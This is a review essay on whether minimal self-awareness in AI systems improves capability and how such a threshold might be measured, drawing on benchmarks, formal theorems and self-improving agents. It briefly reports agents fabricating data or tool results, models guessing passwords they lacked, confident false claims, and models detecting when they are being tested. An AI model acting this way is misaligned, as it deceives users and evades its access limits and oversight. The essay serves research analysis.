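# Does a minimal level of self-awareness make AI systems more capable, and how could such a threshold be measured?

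## What the question asks and where it comes from

Self-awareness, in the functional sense that concerns AI researchers, is a system's capacity to represent and use facts about itself. These facts can be as simple as which files the system has, whether it can run code, or how likely its last answer is to be right. Some researchers suspect that an AI system needs a minimum of this capacity to reach certain levels of ability. Others think that ability improves gradually as self-awareness increases, that self-awareness accompanies ability but adds little to it, or that capable systems can do without it.

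An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which let it open documents, run programs and send messages. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a staff list but forgets to attach it. One agent recognises that it has no list and asks for it. Another makes up a plausible list and summarises that. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a set of test situations for agent hallucination, includes similar examples of both behaviours. One agent filled a spreadsheet with placeholder data, based on assumptions about "industry-standard roles". Another tried several times to send a file through a chat program, then told the user it had failed and marked the task as incomplete. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying what agents do, has separate categories for intermediate behaviours, in which the agent carries on while asking, carries on and flags its assumptions, or silently leaves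 out the part it could not do.

Some of the difference has causes other than self-awareness. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), between a tenth and a quarter of the agents' responses to a failed tool were dishonest, depending on the prompt. The agents either stated a figure that the tool had never returned or made up an excuse for not giving one. The most important factor was whether the tool's reply flagged the failure, and adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut the dishonesty by a factor of about ten. These agents mostly lacked a piece of information, and reported honestly once they had it. Training also matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with the models, describes computer tasks that open on a login screen for which the model has no password. Every production Claude model tried to guess its way in every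 time, which presumably means it had registered that it lacked a password. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded such guessing.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the behaviour with more control. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or an absent tool, so that an agent should carry out one task and should refuse or query the other. An agent gets credit only for handling both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and choosing at random between them scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Skill at knowing when to stop was largely independent of skill at the tasks. This is limited evidence against a tight link between self-awareness and capability, because several of the triggers, such as conflicting documents, are facts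 about the world and have little to do with the agent.

### Function and experience

None of these results depends on whether an agent has subjective experience, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A laptop that dims its screen when its battery runs low uses a fact about itself, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Functional self-awareness starts at about that level and includes far more sophisticated abilities, and researchers can study all of them without settling whether the system has experiences.

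Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) defend this separation at length in *Just aware enough*. By awareness they mean a system's abilities to process, store, retrieve and use information in the service of goal-directed action. They prefer the term to "consciousness" partly because awareness comes in degrees and along several dimensions, whereas people tend to treat consciousness as either present or absent. The closest concept in the consciousness literature is Ned Block's access consciousness, the availability of a state's content for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Meertens and colleagues avoid that term too, because it still implies a unified subject to whom the information is available. They want to ask an engineer's question about artificial systems: "What needs to be there for the system to do x?" The threshold question replaces "what" with "how much self-awareness".

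### The review that named the threshold problem

People suspected that intelligence needs some form of self-reference long before language models existed. Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, recalls that he and many other readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* came away believing that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with "strange loops". Roger Penrose considered self-reference just as important, but argued that no program could capture it and that AI could therefore never succeed. Psychologists approached the subject more modestly by studying metacognition, the monitoring and adjusting of one's own thinking. In a standard model, an object level does the task while a meta level monitors it, estimates confidence, and adjusts effort to match, for example by deciding what to study for longer.

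Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Awareness*, brought these strands together in a review of research on large language models. They define AI awareness as a functional capacity to represent and reason about one's own states, one's capabilities and the surrounding environment, and they divide it into four kinds:

- *Metacognition* is the monitoring and regulation of one's own cognitive processes.
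- *Self-awareness*, in their narrower use of the word, is the recognition of one's own identity, knowledge and limits.
- *Social awareness* is the capacity to interpret what other agents know and intend, and to follow social norms.
- *Situational awareness* is an accurate picture of the environment and of what is likely to happen in it.

They rate language-model chat systems high on metacognition and situational awareness but low on self-awareness and social awareness, and they rate driverless cars high only on situational awareness. These ratings are rough judgements. The question of whether a system needs to represent itself covers metacognition, self-awareness in the narrow sense, and the part of situational awareness that concerns the system's own circumstances. It mostly excludes social awareness.

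The review's central claim is that awareness supports capability, and that more aware agents tend to behave more intelligently. Much of the support comes from methods that add a self-checking step. In Reflexion, an agent attempts a task, receives feedback such as a failed software test, writes a critique of its attempt and tries again, which substantially improves its benchmark results. In Voyager, an agent playing *Minecraft* chooses its next goal based on its inventory and surroundings. Li and colleagues also describe work in which probing a model's knowledge showed, with over 85% accuracy, whether it knew something, although the model often failed to express this in its answers.

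These examples support the claim less than they seem to. In Reflexion, a failed test gives the agent new information about the world, so self-monitoring alone does not explain the gain. The review itself cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models often fail to improve, and sometimes get worse, when they correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The review also treats chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, as closely tied to metacognition. If metacognition is defined that broadly, almost any improvement in reasoning counts as an improvement in awareness, and the link to capability holds more or less by definition.

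Li and colleagues acknowledge much of this in section 4.4 of their review, where they make three admissions that gave rise to the threshold question in its present form. The first is that the direction of cause is unclear. Researchers have mostly tried to improve reasoning, planning or safety, and have seldom tried to raise a particular form of awareness, so nobody can tell whether awareness produces the gains or whether general improvement also raises scores on awareness tests. A common cause (a confounder), such as model size, could also raise both.

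The second admission is that no training method makes awareness its main goal. Children are explicitly taught how to reflect on their own work, but according to the review, models pick up whatever awareness they have while training for something else. This makes it very hard to separate the contribution of awareness from that of general skill.

The third concerns measurement. Tests for the four kinds of awareness differ so much that progress on one rarely carries over to another, and Li and colleagues see no principled way to quantify "the minimal awareness threshold required for robust capability enhancement". That wording presupposes that such a minimum exists, but nothing in the review shows that it does. An earlier passage suggests that some aspects of awareness may appear suddenly once models reach a critical size and complexity. That would be the reverse, a minimum level of capability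 needed for awareness. The two thresholds are easy to confuse when awareness and capability scores jump in the same generation of models.

They propose training objectives that reward awareness directly, a common suite of tests, and experiments that can establish cause, namely ablation studies and counterfactual interventions. The later benchmark *AwarenessBench* (2026) is a step towards a common suite. The models they discuss, such as OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now far behind the leading ones, but a stronger model does not by itself show whether awareness improves capability or results from it.

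### Several capacities under one word

"Self-awareness" covers at least five capacities that researchers can test separately, and a system may have one of them without the others.

*Confidence monitoring* means tracking how likely one's answer is to be right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 was more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but made slightly more false factual claims.

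*Knowledge of one's limits* is knowing what one can and cannot do in general. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent models to estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a composite measure of model ability. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models tended to underrate themselves.

A *self-model* is an internal representation of one's own states, body, abilities or likely behaviour. The models Variengien tested could name their family, Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version. They barely revised their self-models even when they had web access and could test themselves by running code. He suspects that these self-models come more from training text about older models than from anything the models have done themselves. The experiments were quick, but they show that models can solve very hard tasks while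 having a poor idea of which model they are.

*Introspection* is stricter than self-description because it requires a model to base its report of an internal state on that state, not on the visible text or general knowledge about AI. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and checked whether the model would report something unusual and name the concept. Sometimes it did, though he calls the ability highly unreliable. Researchers dispute whether this counts as introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably tell such tampering from manipulation of the input text. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated the experiments on a wide range of models and describes the results as "fairly messy".

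AI safety researchers use *situational awareness* to mean a system's knowledge of what kind of system it is and whether it is in training, in a test or in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models. In all six, internal activity at some layers distinguished tests from other settings, but the models' written output only partly expressed this distinction.

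There is no reason to expect all five capacities to affect capability in the same way. An agent that can tell which of its answers are unreliable can retry those, so confidence monitoring could clearly improve its results. Knowing its version number doesn't help a model prove a theorem in algebra, though it may help an agent decide which jobs to hand to another model. Recognising a test could change a model's score without changing its underlying skill. We can therefore infer little about the other capacities from a finding about one, and we can't answer how much self-awareness an AI needs until someone specifies the capacity and the task.

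### Four claims and the means of testing them

People who say self-awareness matters for AI may mean quite different things. The differences are clearest in what each claim implies would happen if researchers weakened a system's self-awareness and changed nothing else.

| Claim | Meaning | Expected effect of weakening the capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Below some minimum, a given level of performance is out of reach | Performance drops below that level, and no substitute restores it |
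| Helps by degrees | More of it brings better performance, with no special minimum | Performance declines roughly in step |
| Results from capability | Growing ability produces it | Possibly none; the claim concerns where the capacity comes from |
| Unnecessary | A system can perform as well without it | None, or a loss that the system can make good in another way |

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, come close to the first claim. They call embodied sentience "an essential capability to enable general intelligence", in part because it allows agents to be self-aware and to align their decisions with higher-level goals. But they define sentience as the ability to have subjective experiences, so their claim ties a function that experiments can test to a feeling that experiments can't detect. Li and colleagues mostly argue that awareness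 helps by degrees, but they leave open that some forms of it may be prerequisites for advanced reasoning.

Aaronson combines the last two claims. He observes that nobody had to build self-reference into today's models, and that their fluent talk about themselves "popped out as a byproduct". This counts against the older expectation that designers would have to build it in. It doesn't show whether the models now rely on something like self-reference, since training can produce a capacity because the tasks reward it. The claims can also be true together, at different stages. General ability might first produce some self-monitoring, which might then become indispensable for longer and less supervised work.

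Telling them apart depends on separating first-order performance, which is how well a system solves problems, from second-order performance, which is how well it judges its own solutions. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. The first states 90% confidence on every correct answer and 40% on every wrong one, while the second states 70% on all of them. Their first-order scores are identical. The second model is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy, but its confidence can't be used to pick out which answers to check. The first model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, even though it is badly calibrated. Researchers measure that separation with the Type-2 AUROC, the probability that a system is more confident on a randomly chosen correct answer than on a randomly chosen wrong one. The first model scores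 1 and the second scores 0.5, which is chance.

Ablation, which neuroscientists would call a lesion, means removing or silencing part of a system to see what stops working. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) applies it to small artificial agents that contain a dedicated self-model. The experimenters run the same trained agent twice, once intact and once with the self-model's output replaced by zeros, and compare how the agent behaves and how well it judges its own behavior. The human parallel is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see.

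A large language model has no such labelled part to remove, so researchers more often use steering, in which they find a direction in the model's internal activity that correlates with a property, then add or subtract it while the model runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that such interventions gave some control over whether models treated a situation as a test. Steering is a kind of counterfactual edit, which changes a single internal state, belief or piece of training data and holds the rest fixed. Holding the rest fixed is the hard part in practice, because a direction that carries information about the system itself may also carry other information needed for the task.

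## The view that advanced abilities require some self-awareness

Two arguments support this view. The first is that an agent able to reach many different goals must have learned how its world works, and because the agent is part of that world, it must have learned something about itself too. Researchers have proved a version of the claim that such an agent must have learned about its world, but it is much less certain that the agent must also have a model of itself. The second argument is that a system can't keep improving for long unless it can judge its own abilities and change the way it learns.

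### Why a general agent must model its environment

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that agents able to handle a wide range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of their surroundings. For these agents, the result contradicts Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from acting and reacting without an internal one.

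The proof concerns a simplified environment with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses among at least two actions, and each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The simplest goal is a single condition that the agent must bring about now, at the next step or eventually. Other goals are chains of conditions that the agent must meet in order, or a choice between such chains. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, written n, is the number of conditions in its longest chain.

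The theorem assumes little more than that the agent is competent and chooses without randomness, so its training and internal design can be anything. Competent means that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. The failure rate, δ, limits the agent's regret, which is its shortfall from the best possible result. If a perfect agent would reach some goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it at least 72% of the time.

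An outsider can work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. Suppose the outsider wants to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. They give the agent the goal of pushing the door 100 times and having it open either at most k times or more than k times. The agent must commit to one alternative at the start. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. The outsider raises k one step at a time, and the point where the agent's choice switches gives an estimate near 30%. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a predictive model of the whole environment, so the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) must already have contained that information.

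An estimate of a probability P obtained this way is off by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 at depth 101 and about 0.007 at depth 10,001. Reliability matters less than depth. At depth 101, raising the failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 only loosens the bound to 0.1. The result does not hold at depth one, because Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities, even partly, from the behaviour of an agent that is perfect only at goals one step ahead.

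Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every one of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate the theorem predicts. This makes the result more relevant to real agents, which are rarely competent at everything. The result concerns what information a policy contains and, as the researchers point out, doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan.

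### Hidden states and average performance

Real agents often act partly at random and can't see everything that matters. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to both cases, provided the failure rate is below one half. The proof requires that limit because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal gets at least half of the best possible success rate and reveals nothing. Cifuentes also showed that goals offering just two chains are enough for agents that choose without randomness, so the agent can be much less general than the original theorem assumed.

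Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to hidden states is weaker than it sounds. The goals in the proof refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach one without being able to tell that it has. After its opening choice, it can succeed by moving at random because it has unlimited time. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, it could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the underlying world, for instance in an environment where every state looks the same.

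*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) takes a different approach that bears more directly on self-awareness. It proves selection theorems, which start from an agent's good performance and derive what the agent must keep track of internally. The theorems assume low regret only on average over a given family of tasks, and they allow the agent to choose randomly. In each task, the agent uses its history of observations and actions to bet on whether a certain event will follow if it carries out a prescribed sequence of actions.

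Suppose two histories end in the same observation, but an event has a 75% chance of following one and a 25% chance of following the other. An agent that remembers which history it is in wins 75% of its bets. An agent whose memory merges the two must bet the same way in both, so it wins 50% on average, a third less. If such merged cases make up 30% of the tests, the agent's average regret is at least 10%, so an agent with lower regret must have merged fewer. Performance alone is therefore enough to establish a minimum for what the agent remembers. By the same reasoning, if a change in hidden conditions reverses the best bet, a successful agent must track which conditions currently hold.

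Nayebi adds that "necessity is task-relative," so no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its goals never test. Nayebi's tests fix the actions in advance, so they never depend on what the agent would choose to do or how often it would make mistakes. Showing that an agent needs a self-model as well as a world model would require tasks in which the right answer depends on facts about the agent.

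### When the agent is part of what it must predict

The agent's body is the easiest case, because the theorems also cover a robot's wheels and motors if a modeller counts them as part of the environment. A general agent then has to encode what happens when it drives its left wheel, just as it encodes what happens when it pushes a door. If damage weakens the wheel but the camera image stays the same, Nayebi's memory result applies, and the robot must distinguish the damaged condition from the healthy one wherever they call for different bets. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) describes a robot that Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built in 2006, which continually inferred a model of its own shape and used it to recover after damage. Such a robot has a self-model in the modest sense that it represents its body, but the theorems don't require it to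 treat that body differently from any other object.

A proof that capable agents contain a model of their environment leaves open whether they can predict their own behaviour, including their mistakes. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of model in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*. An environment model predicts observations from actions, an agent model predicts actions from observations, and a joint model predicts how the whole exchange will actually unfold. They show that the information sufficient for one of these predictions is in general not sufficient for another.

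That ability does help with some ordinary tasks. For example, an agent might have the choice of doing a job itself or handing it to another system that succeeds half the time. The agent would succeed 75% of the time on half of the jobs and 25% of the time on the rest. If it can't tell the two kinds apart, it gets 50% of the jobs done whatever it does. If it can tell them apart perfectly, it keeps the first kind, passes on the second, and gets 62.5% done. To reach 60%, it has to sort 90% of the jobs correctly. The agent's success here depends on how well it knows its limits, and reaching a chosen success rate requires a minimum level of that knowledge.

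Even here, the agent doesn't need to have the knowledge itself, because a human dispatcher who knew its record could sort the jobs equally well. The agent might also manage with a rule such as "pass on anything in Finnish", which tracks a weakness without representing it as one.

Self-knowledge can also save effort, because a system that knows its own habits could use a far smaller model. In one example from Baltieri and colleagues, the environment has a hidden setting, 0 or 1, that the agent can only observe through noise. One action resets the setting at random and the other holds it fixed. An agent that can hold the setting indefinitely can keep gathering evidence, and a model that covers every such possibility needs infinitely many states. But if the agent is a simple controller that never holds more than twice before resetting, a joint model of the controller and its environment needs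 only five states, because it can ignore everything the controller will never do. Self-knowledge could therefore be useful, but it isn't necessary here, since the controller has three memory states and works without containing the five-state model.

#### Other agents that predict it

An agent has more reason to model itself when other agents are trying to predict what it will do. Their expectations affect how they act, so to predict them, the agent has to consider what they expect of it. They may in turn be considering what it expects of them, and so on without end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical theory of agents that handle this regress by predicting themselves. A standard learning agent is decoupled, meaning that it treats its own decision-making as outside the world it predicts. An embedded agent, an idea the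 paper takes from Demski and Garrabrant, considers possible universes that include itself, and predicts its own actions along with what it will observe.

If another agent runs on the same underlying model, an embedded agent can treat evidence about either one as evidence about the other. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A decoupled agent treats its twin's choice as fixed. Defecting scores more whatever the twin chooses, so both defect and get 1 point each. An embedded agent expects its twin to choose as it does, so it compares the 3 points for mutual cooperation with the 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

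The theory requires that the universe the agent actually lives in be among those it considers, a demanding condition known as a grain of truth. When this holds, the agent's predictions converge on the truth, even though the other agents are learning and changing. Meulemans and colleagues designed idealised agents that meet the condition while considering every computable universe and initially treating simpler ones as more likely.

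They prove that agents with this kind of self-prediction can predict one another consistently and cooperate in ways that decoupled agents cannot, but not that every agent that cooperates successfully must predict itself. Nayebi draws the same distinction about older results on memory, which showed that a perfect controller can use a certain internal state but left open whether it must. Twins that follow a fixed rule of always cooperating get their 3 points without any self-model. The rule fails once some partners are strangers who defect. The agent then needs to know which partners resemble it, which is partly a fact about itself. The decision rule also matters, because an agent that counts only what its choice causes will still defect against a copy, even if it knows that it is facing one.

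### Models that an observer supplies

The idea that control requires a model is much older than these theorems. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published the result now known as the good regulator theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System." They proved less than the title states. According to Richens and colleagues, the theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must choose its actions without randomness. Conant and Ashby interpreted these fixed choices as a model, although an agent that does the same thing in every state would also count as a model by that standard.

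Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by weakening what it means to have a model. An observer first decides what counts as success, for example that a room stays between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, it and its environment stay within the successful states forever. The observer can then take an agent in a given internal state to believe that the environment is in one of the states that can occur with that internal state while regulation continues. Virgo and colleagues proved that beliefs assigned this way always update consistently as the agent acts and receives sensor readings. Every good regulator therefore has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having one.

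The model that the theorem attributes to a system may be trivial. The theorem treats a doorstop holding a door open as having a model, just as it does a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. But the doorstop has only one internal state, and the belief assigned to it never changes. Virgo and colleagues think we needn't take its model seriously. They also draw an informal corollary about systems that regulate themselves, such as an animal keeping its temperature steady. Such a system has a model of its environment, but the theorem doesn't imply that it has a model of itself, so we can't use the theorem to infer self-awareness from self-regulation.

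This objection only slightly weakens the theorem of Richens and colleagues. A doorstop can't meet many different goals that take several steps, and the extraction procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities to within a known error, so the model isn't an optional way of describing the agent. The objection is stronger against the step to self-models. One observer could describe the rule about Finnish as knowledge of the agent's own limits, and another as a fact about which jobs go badly. The agent would make the same choices under either description, so to tell them apart researchers have to look inside the system or intervene on it, as in experiments that switch off an agent's model of its own attention.

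### Whether lasting self-improvement needs metacognition

The second argument doesn't depend on any of these theorems. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that an AI agent can't keep improving across many kinds of task unless it takes charge of its own learning. They use the term metacognitive learning for a higher-level process that monitors and steers how an agent learns, and they divide it into three components:

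- *Metacognitive knowledge* covers what the agent can already do, what a task demands, and which ways of learning are likely to work.
- *Metacognitive planning* settles what to learn next and how.
- *Metacognitive evaluation* checks how well the learning is going and feeds the result into later plans.

They give the example of an athlete taking up a new sport. She knows she has endurance but lacks agility, plans her drills accordingly, tracks how many passes succeed, and looks for a coach when practising alone stops helping.

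In most self-improving AI systems, people choose the tasks, the training method and the measure of success, and the system runs the loop they designed. Liu and van der Schaar call this extrinsic metacognition. It becomes intrinsic when the agent makes these decisions as it learns, even if a person originally programmed it to do so. Liu and van der Schaar expect fixed loops to fail when the domain changes or the agent's own ability grows. For example, a loop that trains a model on its own correct maths solutions would not help it learn fine motor skills. And if an agent's ability to produce answers improves faster than its ability to check them, a loop that depends on its checks stops working.

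Liu and van der Schaar draw their evidence from three systems. In STaR, a language model trains on those of its own chains of reasoning that led to correct answers, and people decide almost everything else. Voyager, a *Minecraft* agent, keeps track of its skills and chooses its next task. It outperformed versions with outside guidance, including a curriculum designed by experts, but its method of learning never changes. In Generative Agents, simulated characters reflect on their experiences in ways that alter their later plans, but the system isn't meant to get better at solving problems. Liu and van der Schaar see more sustained progress where more of the metacognition is intrinsic, meaning done by the system itself, and they acknowledge that only systematic studies could confirm this. The three systems differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. The best single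 piece of evidence is that Voyager did better than the version with the expert curriculum, and this only supports letting the agent choose what to learn.

Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing the work of managing an agent's learning between humans and the agent, because an agent wholly in charge of its own learning could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from what people want. This considerably weakens the claim that advanced abilities require self-awareness in the AI. If people can supply part of the metacognition, the requirement applies to the people and the machine together, and the question becomes how much the machine has to supply.

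### Self-improving agents in 2026

So far, advanced abilities seem to require little self-awareness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers, nearly all of which study improvement against a fixed outside standard, with people auditing the results. How much a system improves depends on how trustworthy its feedback is. Formal proof checkers give the strongest feedback, and a model's unaided assessment of itself gives the weakest. Researchers have largely replaced models' criticism of their own reasoning with outside checks, which has made the systems more reliable. By 2017, programs had reached superhuman level at Go and chess by playing against themselves, using a human-designed learning algorithm that stayed the same throughout.

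This counts against the need for intrinsic evaluation, at least where good outside checks exist. It bears less on planning. Chen and colleagues identify deciding what is worth evaluating as a bottleneck that better checking wouldn't remove, and people still mostly make that decision. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), another survey, is similarly cautious about the general claim, describing metacognition only as something that "may be key" to self-improving agents.

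Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, tested the claim more directly. They started from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and keeps an archive of earlier versions to build on. In the original, people wrote the procedure that generates suggested changes, and the agent can't alter it. A hyperagent combines the part that solves tasks with the part that makes changes, called the meta agent, in one program that the system can edit. It can therefore rewrite how it improves itself, which Zhang and colleagues call metacognitive self-modification. They ran each version five times on two jobs: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward function used to train a simulated robot. The median scores on new tasks were as follows.

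| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original system, customised by people for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Part of the gap between the first two rows is an artefact, so it supports intrinsic metacognition less strongly than it appears to. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave answers in the wrong format, and some of the early improvement came from fixing that. The last row matters more, because the difference between the editable system and the one that people had customised was not statistically significant. In coding, for which people had designed the original machine, the hyperagent's gains were only comparable to the original's. Self-modification removed the need for people to adapt the loop to each job, but it didn't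 clearly produce better results than their loops could.

The best evidence for Liu and van der Schaar's view came when Zhang and colleagues tested meta agents in a new domain. They took meta agents that had evolved on the first two jobs and used them to improve an agent that grades solutions to Olympiad maths problems. These meta agents did substantially better than the starting one, while those from the human-customised system were of little or no help. The successful meta agents had developed useful methods, such as keeping a persistent memory and tracking performance across versions.

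It is unclear how much of this has to do with self-awareness. The fixed meta agent could also read its own code and past results, so the experiment varied whether the system could change its method of improvement without varying how much information it had about itself. Removing the archive reduced performance about as much as keeping the meta agent fixed did. In the main experiments, people also controlled the tests and the rule for choosing which versions to build on, and the underlying language model never changed. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

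A more recent research agent, *Infinity Machine* (2026), separates proposing changes from testing them. Its meta agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, studies recent runs, diagnoses a weakness, proposes one limited edit and predicts which problems the edit will fix. It can edit its own prompt and procedure in this way. A separate program that the meta agent can't alter then tests the edit, rejects it if performance falls by more than a small margin, and holds any suspiciously large gain for a person to review. The program also compares the predictions with the results, and uses a meta agent less often if its predictions keep failing. Accurate self-prediction therefore has a measurable benefit, but the system relies on it only as far as an outside check confirms it. Yang's untested design goes further by having external services, rather than the agent, maintain the agent's official self-model,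 using test results to record its abilities.

### What each argument would make necessary

| Argument | Capacity | Tasks | Minimum implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agents contain world models | Knowledge of what actions lead to | Many goals, several steps deep | Yes, for knowledge of the environment; none for self-knowledge |
| The body is part of the environment | A self-model of the body | Physical tasks where damage or wear changes the best action | Enough to separate conditions that call for different actions |
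| The agent's errors affect the result | Confidence monitoring and knowledge of one's limits | Deciding whether to attempt a job, check it or hand it over | Yes, once someone sets a target, though outside help can substitute |
| Other agents predict it | Prediction of one's own actions | Dealing with agents that resemble it or anticipate it | None derived |
| Lasting self-improvement | Metacognition about one's own learning | Improving across changing domains with little supervision | None stated |

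None of the arguments requires introspection in the strict sense. A robot can learn about its body from its sensors, and an agent can learn its error rate from its track record, and neither needs access to its internal states to do so. The arguments involve situational awareness only slightly, where an agent needs to know whether the other agents it deals with are copies of it.

Where the arguments do imply a minimum level of self-awareness, it rises steadily with the performance required. In the job-sorting example, an agent that sorts at random gets 50% of the jobs done. One that sorts 70% correctly gets 55% done, and the share keeps rising at the same rate to 62.5% with perfect sorting. The minimum therefore depends on the target chosen, and the task gives no reason to treat any one level as the threshold.

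## The view that self-awareness helps by degrees

People who think self-awareness helps by degrees expect most real cases to resemble the job-sorting example. A system that knows more about its own abilities makes slightly better choices about what to attempt, when to stop and what to check again, and these small improvements add up.

Self-knowledge can only improve results by changing a decision. Research has concentrated on five responses, each of which depends on a different one.

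| Response | Decision that self-knowledge changes | Source of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Whether to give an answer at all | Errors avoided, where a wrong answer costs more than none |
| Asking for help | Whether to go ahead on a guess or ask someone | Information that the other person supplies |
| Calling a tool or a stronger model | Whether to rely on one's own knowledge and reasoning | Better results on the jobs passed on, and money saved on the rest |
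| Spending more effort | How long to think, or how often to try, on each problem | Effort moved away from problems that don't need it |
| Correcting errors | Which answers to change, and how | Wrong answers put right, minus right answers spoiled |

Declining to answer, asking a question or calling a tool doesn't change how well a system solves problems itself. An agent that declines every question it would have got wrong still answers the same number correctly, and when an agent passes hard problems to a stronger model, the extra successes come from that model. Only extra effort and error correction can directly improve what the system achieves alone.

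### Asking a model to correct itself

The first attempts to get these gains from language models, such as Reflexion in 2023, relied on prompts. Huang and colleagues found that such attempts often failed without outside feedback.

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, measured how often a second attempt avoids the mistake made in the first. They asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, to write trick questions for a psychological test. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and couldn't copy a question already in the test. Software picked out the failures, and the model then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice and tried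 again.

The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. But among 567 second attempts that failed, 484 (85%) failed in the same way as the first. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads after wrongly reasoning that it was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it defended this choice and submitted the riddle again.

The 85% figure is less damning than it seems, because some kinds of failure were so common that about 75% would have matched by chance. The comparison with a plain retry is more informative. Having the model replace its failed questions without reflecting worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection. Only a full explanation of the failure did better, by roughly one extra question, so most of the improvement came from having another try. The models are now well over a year old, and the grades that language models gave the questions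 agreed only moderately with human grades. Even so, any claim that reflection helps needs a comparison with a plain retry.

### KnowSelf

Prompts can only draw on whatever self-knowledge a model already has. Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, tried to train more of it, using a method they named KnowSelf. They started from step-by-step records of correctly completed tasks and asked the untrained agent to predict each next action. They then labelled each step by how the agent did:

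- *Fast thinking:* the first prediction was right, so the step stayed as it was.
- *Slow thinking:* the first prediction was wrong, but the agent got it right when told to think again. The training text for this step contained the wrong action, a reflection marker, the agent's second thoughts and the right action.
- *Knowledgeable thinking:* both predictions were wrong. The training text contained a knowledge marker, a relevant rule and the right action.

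GPT-4o wrote the rules by comparing good actions with bad ones. The labels depend on what this particular agent can do at each step, so in principle the agent can learn from them about itself as well as about the task.

In training, the agent first learned to imitate the marked text, then to prefer the correct versions to its own wrong outputs. In use, it produces the markers itself. After a reflection marker, it reconsiders its action, and after a knowledge marker, a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, picks a rule for it.

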